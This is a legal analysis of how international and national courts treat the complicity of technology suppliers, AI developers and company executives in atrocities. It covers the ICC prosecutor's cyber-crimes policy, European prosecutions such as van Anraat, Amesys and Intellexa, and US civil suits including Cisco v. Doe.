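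Heller's argument is a good answer to the claim that every death caused by a machine must have a guilty human behind it. If a weapon really did kill fewer civilians, having nobody to convict for some of its errors would be a weak reason to ban it. But a court cannot use his comparison to decide whom to blame for a particular strike. A person who chooses a flawed threshold can pass the same mistake to hundreds of officers, whereas a soldier who misidentifies a tank makes only one.

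Bo also warns that courts may blame the wrong person. After aviation accidents, investigators often focused on the pilot even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying. When one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and dropped the investigation of the company. A court that did the same in a targeting case would convict the officer who had 20 seconds to decide, without examining the role of the people who designed the system.

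### Help given before anyone plans a crime

Suppose an engineer builds a school database that records pupils' religion so that schools can arrange religious lessons. Six years later a new government uses it to find families to detain. The database has a substantial effect on the crime, and under ICTY case law the six-year gap does not in itself prevent liability. The engineer is still innocent because there was no criminal plan to know about when they built the database.

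The answer changes if the original customer was a secret police force already notorious for torture and unlawful killings. For the ICTY, it was enough that a helper knew one of a number of crimes would probably be committed, without knowing exactly which, if one of them then was. The ICC's stricter approach to knowledge makes liability harder to establish, particularly under Article 25(3)(d), because a contributor cannot know of a group's intention before the group has formed it.

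A war crime must also be connected to an armed conflict, and a programmer may finish work years before a war begins. Bo argues that programmers' control can continue after they finish the code, through its effects in the war. That may help show that they caused the deaths, but not what they knew when they wrote the code.

### General models

Under the ICTY's test, a helper must be aware of the essential elements of the perpetrator's crime. A company with a million customers can be almost certain that some of them will misuse its general AI model, but that general expectation does not meet the test, because it differs from knowing that a particular police force will use the model to persecute people.

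Liability is therefore more likely for the people who deal with a particular customer. Suppose the company's security team discovers that a ministry is using the model to sort detainees by religion, and tells the account manager, who renews the contract. The manager knows what the ministry is doing, but the researcher who trained the model may not.

A competitor's ability to supply a similar model would not clear the manager. But if the ministry used the model only to correct spelling in its reports, the model's effect on the detentions would be too small for complicity.

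A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download often never learns who uses it. Such a developer is hard to convict as an accomplice, even if publishing the model was careless.

### Updates and maintenance

Unlike a shipment of pesticide, software often needs its supplier's continuing help. After a firm delivers a face-matching system, one of its engineers may learn from a colleague that the police are using it to round up a minority. Even if the engineer was innocent at delivery, any later update is a new act of assistance, now given with the relevant knowledge. Coco's example of a guilty supplier explicitly includes one who only maintains the system.

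The kind of update still matters. Retraining the system to recognise the minority's faces more accurately clearly helps the police find people to detain. A security patch that protects every customer from hackers is much less connected to the detentions, though it could have a substantial effect if the system would otherwise stop working.

In a war, the army may ask programmers to change target settings before or during an operation. Bo argues that a court must then ask what the programmers could foresee about the particular attack, not just about the weapon in general. These programmers are more like the soldiers who choose the targets than like a distant manufacturer.

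A person can commit a crime by omission only if they had a legal duty to act, so an engineer who learns of the abuse and resigns is not normally guilty of failing to disable the system. It is much less clear whether a company that can switch the system off remotely has a duty to do so.

### The ICC prosecutor's policy

The ICC prosecutor has recently paid more attention to people who help with crimes through technology. The Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) describes mass electronic surveillance of every aspect of a group's daily life as a possible element of persecution. Its example of aiding and abetting is a team of cyber operators who use surveillance to locate civilians for a military unit to kill. It also suggests that Article 25(3)(d) might be especially effective against people who facilitate such crimes.

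The draft contains no special rule for developers. For autonomous AI tools with effects that "those who designed or used them" did not intend or foresee, it says only that the usual principles would apply, including the required mental element. The ICCBA, the association of lawyers who practise before the Court, objected that this did not sufficiently address opaque or semi-autonomous systems. It asked the prosecutor to explain how aiding and superior responsibility would work when AI influences human decisions.

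The prosecutor issued the final policy on 3 December 2025. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the policy recognises that AI could facilitate international crimes and that lawyers need to understand how autonomous systems affect responsibility. GMA News reports that the prosecutor's office is ready to prosecute "both the perpetrators and the facilitators" of cyber-enabled crimes. A developer could be a facilitator, but the prosecutor's stated intentions cannot change what the judges require.

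Bo reported in 2025 that there had been no prosecutions for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or AI-enabled targeting. Coco and Scharf and Bazzy, writing in 2026, cite no case against an AI developer and rely on hypothetical cases and older cases such as Katanga's.

Many developers are also beyond the ICC's reach. The Court can try only crimes committed on the territory of a member state or by a member's nationals, unless the UN Security Council refers a situation or a state accepts the Court's jurisdiction. China is not a member, which excludes most of the engineers who built the Xinjiang platform for use inside the country. National courts can apply their own rules on complicity, as Dutch judges did when they convicted the chemicals trader Frans van Anraat.

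## Prosecutions of company executives since 2005

Van Anraat, a private businessman, sold the Iraqi government more than 1,100 metric tons of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, between April 1984 and August 1988, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Dutch Businessman Properly Convicted as Accomplice in Iraqi Mustard Gas Attack* (2010). His 2005 conviction is the earliest result in five sets of European prosecutions. The other four concern French sellers of interception systems, a spyware company in Greece, a cement maker's payments to armed groups in Syria, and an oil company in Sudan. As of early December 2026, van Anraat's was the only conviction known to be final.

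### Van Anraat and Iraq's mustard gas

Iraq's forces used mustard gas against Iranian soldiers and civilians during the 1980–1988 war, and against Kurds in northern Iraq. One attack, on the town of Halabja in March 1988, killed thousands of civilians. Van Anraat bought thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan and resold it through companies in several countries. After 1984 he was Iraq's only supplier, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*.

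Dutch prosecutors charged van Anraat with complicity in genocide and in war crimes. On the war crimes charge, the appeal court in The Hague found he knew that the Iraqis were making mustard gas from his chemical, that their country was fighting a long war, and that they had already used the gas. The court concluded that he was therefore "very aware" that they would use it again "in the ordinary course of events". On this reasoning, he could be complicit without knowing which towns Iraq would attack.

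Article 30 of the Rome Statute uses the same phrase about the ordinary course of events, so van Anraat might well have met the ICC's knowledge standard too, though not necessarily its purpose test. Iraq's earlier use of the gas counted heavily against him.

The court also had to connect the chemical with particular attacks. Under Dutch law, an accomplice must have provided the opportunity or the means for the crime, but the help need not be indispensable, as long as it promoted the crime or made it easier. A supplier therefore cannot argue in defence that the customer could have bought the same thing elsewhere. Van Anraat's case was not a hard test of this rule, because Iraq had no other supplier for most of the period.

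Both the trial court and the appeal court acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide. Some international tribunals require the accomplice to know of the intent to destroy a group, but under Dutch law it can be enough that the accomplice knowingly accepted a reasonable chance of it. The appeal court did not choose between these standards because the evidence did not meet even the lower one. Van Anraat was convicted only on the basis that he knew the government was gassing people, which did not prove he knew it intended to destroy a group.

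In the later appeals, he argued among other things that the Dutch statute, which referred to the "laws and customs of war", was too vague. He compared mustard gas with American napalm in Vietnam and with nuclear weapons, and said he could not have been expected to realise that his business was illegal. The European Court of Human Rights replied that different rules governed those weapons. The court added that customary law already prohibited mustard gas when he was selling the ingredient, and that he could have taken legal advice. He also argued that Dutch courts could not try him as an accessory because Saddam Hussein had immunity, but he raised this too late for the Dutch Supreme Court to have to answer it.

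The trial court had sentenced him to 15 years. The appeal court increased the sentence to 17 years in 2007, and the Supreme Court reduced it by six months in 2009 because the proceedings had lasted so long. In 2012 a prosecutor asked Dutch judges to confiscate more than a million euros of his profits.

### Amesys and Nexa

The French company Amesys sold technology much closer to an AI surveillance system. In 2007 it signed a contract to supply Muammar Gaddafi's Libya with tools for intercepting communications and analysing the data. The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the company's role in August 2011. Two months later the human rights federation FIDH and the French Human Rights League filed a criminal complaint for complicity in torture. French courts can hear such a case under the UN Convention against Torture, even if the torture took place abroad and neither the torturers nor the victims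 were French.

The Paris prosecutor's office opposed the case from the start, arguing that the alleged facts could not amount to a crime. An investigating judge disagreed and opened an inquiry. The prosecutors appealed and lost in January 2013.

Five Libyans then told the judge that Gaddafi's forces had identified them through their electronic communications, arrested them during the 2011 uprising and tortured them. A sixth said he was arrested in late 2009 and interrogated about messages he had exchanged. The judge also obtained archives from the security services in Tripoli, which show officers tracking opponents by their email addresses. This is good evidence that surveillance led to torture, but weaker evidence of what anyone at Amesys knew, particularly in 2007.

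FIDH maintains that Amesys knew, when it made the sales, that Libya would use the equipment against the opposition. The company says it signed the contract while Western governments were improving relations with Libya, which had said it wanted to fight terrorism. *Amesys lawsuit (re Libya)*, a summary by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, reports that the company also denies the equipment could monitor telephone lines and says it complied with French, European and international law. Diplomatic approval might explain why a manager thought the sale was lawful, but it would be a poor answer to later reports of torture. The charges cover the years up to 2011, so anything the company learned after delivery could matter if it was still helping the Libyans then.

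In June and July 2021, investigating judges charged the company, two executives and two employees. One of the executives was Philippe Vannier, chief executive until 2010, as Elzas reported in *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges* (2021). In France, such a charge makes someone a formal suspect but does not yet send them to trial.

Amesys, the two executives and the two employees all asked the Paris appeal court to cancel the charges against them. In November 2022 the court upheld the charges against the company and the executives but cancelled those against the employees. Neither TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives* nor FIDH's statement on the ruling gives the court's reasons for treating the employees differently.

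French judges may charge a person at this stage only if there is serious or consistent evidence of involvement. The appeal court may have found too little evidence that the employees knew about the torture, thought that they had contributed too little to it, or found a procedural fault. An engineer could take some comfort from a ruling based on the employees' small contribution but almost none from one based on a procedural fault, so the decision is weak evidence that French law spares ordinary staff.

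The second French case concerns Nexa Technologies, run by former Amesys executives. It sold Egypt a system called Cerebro, which can follow a person's communications in real time from an email address or phone number, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *French technology firm Nexa indicted for complicity in torture* (2021). FIDH and its partners accused the company of helping President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi's government track down opponents. In 2021 judges charged Nexa, its president Olivier Bohbot, its director general Renaud Roques and its former president Stephane Salies with complicity in torture and enforced disappearances. Nexa's lawyer declined to comment on the charge against the company.

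In December 2022 the Paris appeal court quashed the charges against Nexa and its managers but let the inquiry continue. VOA's *Spyware Charges Against French Company Dropped* reports the decision but not the court's reasons. Access to evidence may have been a factor. After Gaddafi fell, Libyan victims could testify freely and documents from his security services came to light, whereas Sisi's government has stayed in power in Egypt. This is a guess, and the two cases may have differed in other ways.

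The Amesys case had not gone to trial by April 2025, more than thirteen years after the complaint, according to TRIAL International's latest update. The appeal court had ordered the judges to carry out further steps that the defence and the prosecutors wanted, and a technical expert was working on the case. The expert may have to determine the system's capabilities, which Amesys disputes.

### Intellexa and Predator

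Greek prosecutors charged four people connected to the Predator spyware with ordinary privacy and computer offences, so they did not have to prove that anyone had tortured or persecuted the people whose phones were targeted.

The scandal broke in 2022, when the journalist Thanasis Koukakis discovered that Predator spyware had infected his phone. A few months later Nikos Androulakis, an opposition party leader, learned that his phone had been targeted too. On 26 February 2026, after 39 hearings, a single judge in an Athens misdemeanour court convicted all four defendants. Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026) describes their positions. Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer, founded the company behind Predator, Intellexa, which the United States sanctioned in 2024. Sara Hamou was his business partner, and Felix Bitzios was a shareholder and former deputy administrator. Yiannis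 Lavranos owned Krikel, a company allegedly used to procure the spyware.

The indictment listed 116 alleged targets. According to To Vima, the judge counted 87 victims after excluding people who had received only test messages and allowing for overlapping identities. He convicted the defendants of interfering with personal data systems, violating the confidentiality of communications and illegally accessing information systems. The convictions covered both successful and attempted intrusions.

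He also found that the four had acted jointly, with common intent and in cooperation with third parties. They were therefore convicted of committing the offences themselves, and the rules on aiding someone else's crime mattered much less. The judge said he had relied on witnesses and documents but left the detailed reasoning to his written judgment, so his oral summary in court does not show what proved each defendant's knowledge.

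Knowledge is easier to prove with spyware than with a database, because a person who sells a tool for secretly accessing phones knows that the customer will use it to do that. The seller can still plausibly claim to have believed that the customer had legal authority to do so.

in.gr's *Tal Dilian to Mega* (2026) quotes Dilian as saying in his defence that his company supplies Predator only to authorised governments and law enforcement agencies, and that they choose the targets. He said he had stayed silent during the trial but would "not be a scapegoat", and that he planned to appeal.

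In July 2026 a filing by Dilian in his defamation suit against Koukakis in Israel came to light. Politis' *New Filing in Israel Reignites Greek Wiretapping Case* (2026) reports that he said he had sold Predator to Greek state authorities, called the sale "entirely legal" and denied any part in illegal surveillance. The Greek government has always denied buying or using Predator. Its spokesman dismissed the filing as a lawyer's assertions and pointed to earlier judicial decisions that had closed the case against state agencies.

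Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* notes that Supreme Court prosecutors had cleared those agencies and officials in 2024. A court has convicted people who supplied the spyware, but nobody has been convicted of ordering its use. Dilian has some reason to complain about this, but it does not show that he is innocent.

The court sentenced each of the four defendants to 126 years and eight months. Because the offences were misdemeanours, they would have to serve only eight years, and the court suspended that term pending appeal. None of them was in court for the verdict, according to Courthouse News. The judge sent the file back to prosecutors, who may investigate the four and others for more serious offences, including espionage.

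The simpler charges are also narrower. Intellexa's clients have included Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, according to ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal*. A conviction for hacking phones in Greece provides no redress to anyone the group may have spied on in Sudan.

### Lafarge in Syria

The Lafarge executives were convicted of financing armed groups fighting in Syria, not of complicity in those groups' atrocities. Although they did not help a state, their case is useful because it shows how a recent court dealt with managers who said they had been forced to cooperate.

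The French cement maker Lafarge owned a plant at Jalabiya in north-eastern Syria that began production in 2010, a year or so before civil war broke out. When other French companies left in 2012, Lafarge evacuated its foreign staff, but its Syrian employees kept the plant running. The company paid nearly 5.6 million euros in 2013 and 2014 to Islamic State, the al-Nusra Front and Ahrar al-Sham to get lorries, raw materials and workers through. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted the company, four former executives and several intermediaries, as Justice Info's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) reports.

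There was little doubt that the executives knew whom they were dealing with. Bruno Lafont, the chief executive, had approved the principle of doing business with the groups, and his deputy Christian Herrault had led negotiations with Islamic State. According to the judgment, Herrault called its members "hardcore" terrorists. The presiding judge said that "no one could have been unaware" of Islamic State's atrocities. The Flick tribunal had reasoned similarly about donations to the SS. In both cases, prosecutors did not have to link a payment to a particular killing.

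The defendants said they had been victims of extortion and had kept the plant open partly to protect their employees. The court rejected both claims. It found that Lafarge had "full decision-making autonomy" and could have closed the plant once it knew what the groups were demanding. The company had also gained from the arrangement, which got its lorries passes and held back Turkish competitors. Syrian employees testified about snipers, kidnappings and threats of dismissal if they did not come to work.

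The Nuremberg judges had considered a similar question about necessity in the Flick case. Lafarge's managers had a weaker claim of necessity than Flick's because they could have stopped production and gone on living safely in France. A software company threatened by a foreign police force can usually leave the country too, although its local staff may not be able to.

Lafont received six years in prison and Herrault five, and both went to prison the same day. Two former heads of the Syrian business, Bruno Pescheux and Frédéric Jolibois, received five years and three years, with two of Jolibois's years suspended. The company was fined 1.125 million euros, the maximum for financing terrorism. The company and the four men share a further fine of 4.57 million euros for breaching sanctions.

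Lafont and Herrault appealed against the whole judgment. On 26 May the appeal court released them on bail and barred them from leaving mainland France, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris's *Demandes de mise en liberté dans le dossier de financement du terrorisme* (2026). The court considered only whether they needed to be in custody before the new trial, so their release is not evidence of how strong their appeals are.

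A separate inquiry into complicity in crimes against humanity was still open when the Paris court gave its verdict. Investigating judges had charged the company in that inquiry in June 2018 (Cour de cassation, 2024). The case will be a better guide than the verdict to how French law treats businesses that help with atrocities, if it ever reaches trial.

### Lundin in Sudan

Swedish prosecutors accuse two oil executives of asking a government to use force. Ian Lundin was chief executive of his family's company, Lundin Oil, from 1998 to 2002, and Alexandre Schneiter was its vice president. In 1999, during the Sudanese civil war, the company found oil in Block 5A, in what is now South Sudan.

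According to the prosecution, the two men asked Sudan's government to make its military responsible for security at the exploration field. The army and an allied militia then attacked the area to take control of it. They bombed it from transport planes, shot civilians from helicopters, and burned villages and crops. The charge is complicity in grave war crimes. In March 2026 the prosecutor asked for ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter, according to Justice Info's *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs accused in Sudan*.

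Lundin and Schneiter deny the charges and say the company did not have the relationship with the government that the prosecution describes. One of their lawyers, Per E Samuelson, said in October that anything but a complete acquittal was unthinkable (Johansson, 2026, *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*).

Stockholms tingsrätt has postponed its verdict from 3 December 2026 to 17 February 2027 because it needs more time to write it, according to the court's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026).

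If the prosecutors prove their account, the executives will resemble Bernhard Weiss, who asked for prisoners of war, more than a supplier who filled an order. But asking an army to guard an oil field is not in itself a crime. The judges will have to decide what the two men asked for and what they understood the army would do.

The Lundin trial opened in September 2023 and lasted 243 days, a Swedish record. The investigators' report ran to 80,000 pages. The defence has submitted a bill of up to 800 million kronor for about a decade of work, as Andersen reported in *Nu kommer nästa miljonnota i Lundinmålet* (2026). Few prosecutors could take on many cases of this size.

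### Who is charged

| Role | Accused | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Independent trader | Frans van Anraat | Final conviction, sentence of 16½ years |
| Founder, president or chief executive | Tal Dilian (Intellexa) | Convicted, 8 years to serve, suspended pending appeal |
| | Bruno Lafont (Lafarge) | Convicted, 6 years, on bail pending appeal |
| | Ian Lundin (Lundin Oil) | Verdict due in February 2027 |
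| | Philippe Vannier (Amesys) | Charged, no trial by April 2025 |
| | Olivier Bohbot, Renaud Roques, Stephane Salies (Nexa) | Charges quashed in 2022, inquiry left open |
| Other executive or manager | Sara Hamou, Felix Bitzios (Intellexa) | Same as Dilian |
| | Christian Herrault (Lafarge) | Convicted, 5 years, on bail pending appeal |
| | Bruno Pescheux, Frédéric Jolibois (Lafarge) | Convicted, 5 years and 3 years |
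| | Alexandre Schneiter (Lundin Oil) | Verdict due in February 2027 |
| | A second executive (Amesys) | Charged, no trial by April 2025 |
| Owner of the company that procured the spyware | Yiannis Lavranos (Krikel) | Same as Dilian |
| Intermediaries and security officers | Several people (Lafarge) | Convicted, 18 months to 7 years |
| Employees below executive level | Two people (Amesys) | Charges cancelled in 2022 |

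The table covers 18 people, not counting Lafarge's intermediaries and security officers. Fourteen of them ran companies or helped manage them. None of the 18 is known to have been charged for writing code. The two Amesys employees may have been engineers, but TRIAL International does not give their jobs, and FIDH describes all four people charged as executives.

One reason is that only Amesys, Nexa and Intellexa sold software, so only their cases were likely to involve software engineers. The cases against Lafarge and Lundin Oil are about payments and requests for protection, which are management decisions, and van Anraat bought and sold a chemical.

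Complaints also tend to name managers. *L'affaire Amesys* (2016) says that FIDH's complaint targeted the company and executives or managers who had taken part in concluding and carrying out the contract. A technician who set up the equipment in Tripoli would also have helped carry out the contract, but campaigners can look up a chief executive's name and will rarely know the technician's.

Executives leave better evidence as well. Contracts, bank transfers and records of negotiations show what they decided and often what they knew. Evidence of what an engineer knew is more likely to be in support tickets and chat messages, if the company has kept them. Prosecutors may also prefer to use junior staff as witnesses, as the British did with Tesch's bookkeeper and stenographers. If a trial of two people can take 243 days, it makes sense to prosecute the people who had the most power to prevent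 the harm.

None of these reasons creates a legal exemption. The Dutch rule that help need only make a crime easier would cover an engineer who knowingly adapted a system for torturers. Courts also convict people well below the top of a company. Lafarge's intermediaries and security officers received up to seven years in prison, a year more than its chief executive, though none of them attended the hearing.

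The table is also a poor guide to an engineer's legal risk. It would look the same whether prosecutors had investigated a thousand engineers and dropped every case or had never investigated one. It omits suppliers whom nobody reported and cases that prosecutors refused to open, as the Paris office tried to do with Amesys. The largest missing group is probably suppliers to governments that still control their own files, including the builders of the Xinjiang platform.

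These cases also do not yield a meaningful conviction rate. Appeal courts could still clear the defendants in Athens and Paris who have appealed, the Swedish judges could acquit both executives, and the Amesys case may never come to trial.

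## Civil suits by victims

Victims who cannot persuade a prosecutor to bring charges can sue for damages. In the United States they have mostly relied on two statutes. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations". Hardly anyone used it until 1980, when an appeal court in New York allowed such a suit over torture. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 makes an individual liable for subjecting someone to torture under the authority of a foreign nation. US citizens can also sue under this act, but nobody can use it to sue a company.

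In May 2011, members of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, sued Cisco, the Californian maker of network equipment, under both statutes. They lost in the Supreme Court fifteen years later, and the ruling left very little room to sue suppliers under either statute.

### What Cisco allegedly built

The appeal judgment in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (Berzon and Christen, 2023) takes its facts from the complaint, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume that the allegations are true. By 1999 an estimated 70 to 100 million people practised Falun Gong. That year the Communist Party began a campaign to make them renounce it and set up Office 610 to run the persecution. The party and the police wanted a system, the Golden Shield, to identify practitioners by what they did online. China lacked the technology to build it and turned to Western companies.

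In 2001 the police chose Cisco to submit the high-level design. According to the plaintiffs, its engineers in San Jose then customised the system by building a library of "signatures", or patterns of internet activity typical of Falun Gong members, and adding new ones through regular upgrades. A later tool picked out emails containing pictures that practitioners liked to forward. The system also kept a "lifetime" profile of each person, including records of past interrogations. Cisco trained the officers who used the system. Nearly all the plaintiffs said interrogators had used information from the Golden Shield while torturing them.

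The complaint also described what people at Cisco knew. One presentation listed the *douzheng* of Falun Gong among the project's key purposes, using a party term for a violent campaign against an enemy. A Cisco software engineer allegedly called the *douzheng* a "major purpose" of the software. Shareholders raised human rights concerns in seven different years between 2002 and 2010.

The plaintiffs sued Cisco, its chief executive, John Chambers, and Fredy Cheung, a vice president of Cisco China. The complaint, reprinted in the *Joint Appendix* (2026), accuses both men of taking part "with both knowledge and intent". It names no engineer as a defendant, although much of the case was about engineers' work, but it includes placeholders for a hundred unnamed defendants.

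Cisco gave a very different account in the *Joint Case Management Statement*. It called the Golden Shield a loose term for an e-government project that connected police offices, and said it sold the same products in China as in the United States. Both sides could be partly right, since a standard router can run alongside custom software. But *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) describes a 2008 presentation, seen by the Associated Press, in which Cisco claimed its products could identify over 90 per cent of Falun Gong material on the web. The presentation makes it hard to believe that nobody at Cisco connected the products with Falun Gong, though it does not show that anyone there knew about the torture.

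### Dismissal and revival

Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, dismissed *Doe I et al v. Cisco Systems, Inc. et al* in September 2014 (Davila, 2014). He accepted that the plaintiffs had properly alleged customisation, but found too weak a link between Cisco's work in California and the abuse in China. He also thought that Cisco might have known the police would arrest practitioners without knowing that they would torture them. He wrote that even a customised system had many ordinary policing uses.

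The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, revived most of the case in July 2023. Judge Berzon noted that the State Department had reported the torture every year since 1999. She applied the knowledge test, which required only that Cisco was aware of a "substantial likelihood" of helping a crime. This is easier to meet than the near certainty that the International Criminal Court generally requires. Berzon rejected the dual-use defence, citing the Zyklon B convictions and the satellite phones that Charles Taylor supplied to rebels in Sierra Leone.

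Berzon thought the allegations would probably also satisfy the purpose test, because Cisco had won lucrative contracts by tailoring its product to the campaign. This reading of "purpose" is broad enough to cover an engineer who adds a search by religion only for the salary, whom the stricter reading would exclude.

Under the Alien Tort Statute, the court treated Cisco and its executives differently. Plaintiffs had to show that the relevant conduct took place in the United States. The engineers' design work in San Jose satisfied this requirement for Cisco, but Chambers had met Chinese leaders in China, and his approval of decisions at headquarters counted only as general oversight. By this reasoning, an engineer who wrote the signatures would have been easier to sue than the chief executive.

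The executives still faced a claim under the Torture Victim Protection Act from Charles Lee, the only US citizen among the plaintiffs. The court held that they were senior enough to influence the project, and contrasted them with Joachim Drosihn, a technician acquitted at the Zyklon B trial. A junior engineer could have cited Drosihn's acquittal as a defence.

Judge Christen agreed about the torture act but would have dismissed the other claims. To hold Cisco liable, a court would first have to find that the Chinese government had abused its own citizens, and she thought the judges should at least have asked the State Department for its view.

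### The Supreme Court's decision

In January 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I*, but only on whether victims could sue for aiding and abetting at all. Its order left out the question of whether a helper must have acted with knowledge or purpose.

On 23 June 2026 the Court held that they could not. The case ended on a motion to dismiss, so no court heard evidence or ruled on whether Cisco had helped to persecute anyone.

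| Question | District court, 2014 | Ninth Circuit, 2023 | Supreme Court, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did enough happen in the United States? | No | Yes for Cisco, no for the executives | Not decided |
| Did the complaint describe substantial help? | No | Yes | Not decided |
| Did it describe knowledge of the abuses? | No | Yes | Not decided |
| Can victims sue helpers under the Alien Tort Statute? | Yes | Yes | No, by 6–3 |
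| Can they sue helpers under the torture act? | No | Yes | No, by 8–1 |

The Alien Tort Statute gives courts the power to hear a case but does not itself give anyone a right to sue. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court said that judges could occasionally create such a right for violations of well-established international norms. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that this task belongs to Congress and that suits of this kind nearly always affect foreign policy. Congress had also provided its own remedy in the Torture Victim Protection Act. The Court had never used the power described in *Sosa*, and Barrett called the class of cases in which it might do so "a null set". Since victims have no right to sue under the statute over the main violation, they also cannot use it to sue those who helped commit it.

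The torture act creates a right to sue, but it does not mention aiding and abetting. Barrett reads "subject" a person to torture as "cause them to undergo it", whereas a helper may be several steps away from the torturer. Barrett accepts in a footnote that someone who orders torture can still be liable.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented on both points. She accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it and of closing the courts to "virtually every future litigant" with such a claim. She rejected the claim that the case threatened foreign policy, because Congress and successive administrations had publicly condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China was not a party and had filed no objection. Such suits had not overwhelmed the courts either, since a study published in 2022 counted only 300 in the statute's history. On the torture act, she argued that a hypothetical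 informant who supplies personal details so that a torturer can exploit a victim's weaknesses has subjected the victim to torture. A supplier of interrogation databases is in much the same position.

Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined her on the older statute. They agreed with the majority's result on the torture act but not with all of its reasoning.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which had filed a brief supporting reversal, stresses that US export rules permitted Cisco's sales. That is a fair point about what Cisco could expect from its own government, but export rules govern which products may leave the country, and a legally exported product can still aid a crime.

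Critics of the ruling include David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who joined a brief for the plaintiffs. In a 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Scheffer argued that the decision makes it easier for American technology companies to help foreign governments repress people. The Constitutional Accountability Center objects that the majority largely ignored the ordinary meaning of "subjects to". The objection is reasonable, but two of the three liberal justices also thought the phrase did not cover helpers.

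The majority's claim about foreign policy is less convincing as a rule for every case. But the US government had supported Cisco in this case, which weakens Sotomayor's argument that the government's condemnations of China showed it would not object to the suit.

The plaintiffs also sued under state law for battery, assault and false imprisonment. Judge Davila never ruled on those claims, so the plaintiffs might still pursue them, but they would face difficult questions about time limits and which country's law applies.

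### The psychologists who worked for the CIA

*Salim v. Mitchell* came closer than the Cisco case to a verdict against individual designers. James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, psychologists working as contractors, designed the CIA's interrogation programme after the attacks of September 2001. Two former prisoners, Suleiman Abdullah Salim and Mohamed Ben Soud, sued them in 2015 together with the family of Gul Rahman, who had died in a secret CIA prison in Afghanistan.

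The psychologists' lawyers compared their clients with Drosihn, arguing that the psychologists also had no power over what happened to the prisoners. In August 2017 Judge Justin Quackenbush nevertheless ruled that the case should go to a jury. The comparison was poor because Mitchell and Jessen had themselves proposed the methods used on the prisoners, whereas Drosihn had not invented the use of Zyklon B on people.

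The parties settled on confidential terms ten days later, before the trial. In a joint statement, the psychologists acknowledged working with the CIA on a programme of coercive methods but said that the abuse of these three men had happened without their knowledge or consent. No court decided whether that was true. By then, both psychologists had testified under oath on video and the suit had brought CIA documents to light, whereas the Falun Gong plaintiffs' case never reached discovery.

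A claim like Salim's would almost certainly fail today. It relied on the Alien Tort Statute, and the *Cisco* ruling covers people who commit torture as well as those who help. The torture act would not support the claim either, because it applies only to people acting under the authority of a foreign nation, and the psychologists worked for the United States.

The ruling may undo a judgment that victims have already won. In 2024 a jury ordered the military contractor CACI to pay 42 million dollars to three Iraqis who had been held at Abu Ghraib prison. In a July 2026 brief, CACI (2026) argues that *Cisco* leaves the courts without jurisdiction and that they must throw out the judgment. The plaintiffs can answer that the Supreme Court expressly left the statute's grant of jurisdiction intact, but they would still have to explain what gives them a right to sue.

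### Suing under hacking law

Victims of spyware can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, which expressly allows civil suits over unauthorised access to people's devices.

Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi women's rights campaigner, sued the Emirati company DarkMatter in Oregon in 2021. She also sued Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, former US intelligence or military operatives who had worked for the company. Earlier that year, the three men had settled a criminal case over their work in the Emirates. Alhathloul says that they hacked her iPhone, and that the surveillance led to her arrest in the Emirates and her imprisonment and torture in Saudi Arabia. Her suit seeks damages from technical staff personally, which makes it unusually relevant to engineers.

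In March 2023 a judge dismissed her first complaint because it did not connect the defendants closely enough with the United States, but allowed her to file a new one. Her suit combined the hacking claim with a claim of persecution under the Alien Tort Statute. After *Cisco*, the persecution claim cannot succeed, but the hacking claim does not depend on that statute.

WhatsApp has already won a case of this kind against NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. It sued in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable for hacking and breach of contract. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages, roughly 376 times the compensation. In October 2025 Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million, but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp.

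The order probably matters more to NSO than the money, but neither does much for the people whose phones NSO's customers attacked. WhatsApp was the plaintiff, and the compensation was for what it had spent dealing with the attacks. WhatsApp sued only companies, so the judgment does not require any NSO engineer to pay.

Hacking law fits spyware well but would not have helped most people in Xinjiang. Recognising someone on a street camera does not involve breaking into their device, and neither does searching records that the government already holds.

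### Protections that contractors claim

Contractors can also argue that a court should not hear the case at all, or that responsibility belongs to the government they worked for.

NSO argued that because its customers were governments, it was covered by sovereign immunity, the rule that protects a state from being sued in another country's courts. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit refused to extend this protection to a private company, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2023. The law is less clear for individuals, because the statute on foreign states' immunity does not cover them and they can still claim immunity under an older rule that protects people who act officially for a foreign state.

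Suppliers to the US government can claim a share of its immunity if they did only what it validly authorised and told them to do. Quackenbush refused to dismiss the case against Mitchell and Jessen on this ground because they had not shown that they merely followed directions. It is harder for people to blame the government for something they proposed themselves, as in Bernhard Weiss's case at Nuremberg.

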